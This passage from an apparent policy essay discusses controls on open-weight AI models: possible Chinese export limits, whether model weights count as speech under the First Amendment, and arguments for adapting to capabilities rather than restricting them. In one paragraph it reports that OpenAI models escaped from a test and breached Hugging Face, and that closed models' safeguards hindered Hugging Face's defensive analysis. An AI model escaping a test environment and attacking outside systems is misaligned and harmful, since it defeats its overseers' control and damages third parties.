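Beijing has more power over Chinese weights than Washington does, since it can act before a developer publishes them. Uren cites reports that the Chinese government is considering export limits on new open models. Beijing has so far encouraged openness, which helps Chinese companies win acceptance abroad, but Uren doubts that it will stay comfortable with releasing ever better hacking tools to anyone. If Beijing did impose limits, people outside China would lose access to new Chinese models without Washington having to police downloads.

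### Whether weights are speech

An American ban or licensing requirement would also have to survive the First Amendment. In the 1990s, courts accepted in Bernstein's case and others that source code can be speech, but no ruling has settled whether weights are. Supporters of protecting weights argue that they are like source code because they are information that developers publish and researchers study to learn how models work.

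Others see an important difference between source code and weights. Programmers write source code and can read one another's, but nobody chooses the individual numbers in a model or can understand the model by reading them. PGP's source code fitted in a book, whereas Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill nearly 2 billion pages, at two characters per weight and 3,000 characters per page. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

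A finding that weights are speech would not settle whether the government can restrict them, because the appeals court in the DeCSS case accepted that the code was speech and still let the law restrict what it did. A government could say that it objects to a model's ability to attack computers, not to any idea its developer wants to express. But a licence requirement raises constitutional problems even if the government has good reasons for it. Mark and Scher argue that restricting the release of open models, or access to hosted ones, would be a prior restraint, the kind of advance permission requirement that the judge struck down in Bernstein's case.

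Vagle concludes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that, despite the uncertainty, any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections. A system with deadlines and court review, which the encryption rules lacked, would be more likely to survive a legal challenge. It would also answer some of the complaints about the June order, which came without warning or published standards.

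First Amendment protection for model weights would mainly cover American developers, hosts and users. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot could not rely on them for what it does in China. An American site that offers K3 for download could still claim protection for itself.

### Restricting spread or adapting to it

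If controls on weights only delay the spread of an ability, governments might do better to prepare for its arrival. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made this case in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She wants society to strengthen its defences during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between an ability's first appearance in a few expensive models and its wider spread. She argues that trying to stop the spread altogether would take ever more intrusive controls as training costs fall.

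*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, similarly suggests that restricting one provider may change only who can get an ability easily and who has to look elsewhere. That difference matters a great deal to ordinary users, as it did with music, but less to a criminal gang that has a reason to look.

Open models can also help defenders. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test breached Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, their safeguards interfered because the developers could not tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

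One argument for restrictions is that defenders often adapt more slowly than the technology spreads. Suppose a closed model finds a set of software flaws, hospitals need 200 days to install the fixes, and an equally capable open model appears after 120 days. The hospitals are exposed for 80 days. A restriction that delays the open model by 60 days would cut this to 20 days, as would installing the fixes in 140 days. A government can both restrict access and speed up the fixes.

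Biology is different because some defences cannot start early. Vaccine makers need to know the pathogen first, so delaying open models that can help design one does not bring its vaccine any closer. Governments could use the delay for general measures such as mandatory screening of DNA orders, but the United States missed its own 2025 deadline for revising its screening rules.

Publishing a model's weights also removes the chance to correct a mistake, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary*. They do not conclude that governments should ban open-weight models, and in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* they call for better technical safeguards, new standards and a better-prepared society.

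*Responsibility follows control* proposes that a government block a model's release, open or closed, only when safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Most of what open-weight models do would clearly not justify blocking a release. An ability to reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen probably would, but a government would have to discover this ability before the developer published the weights.
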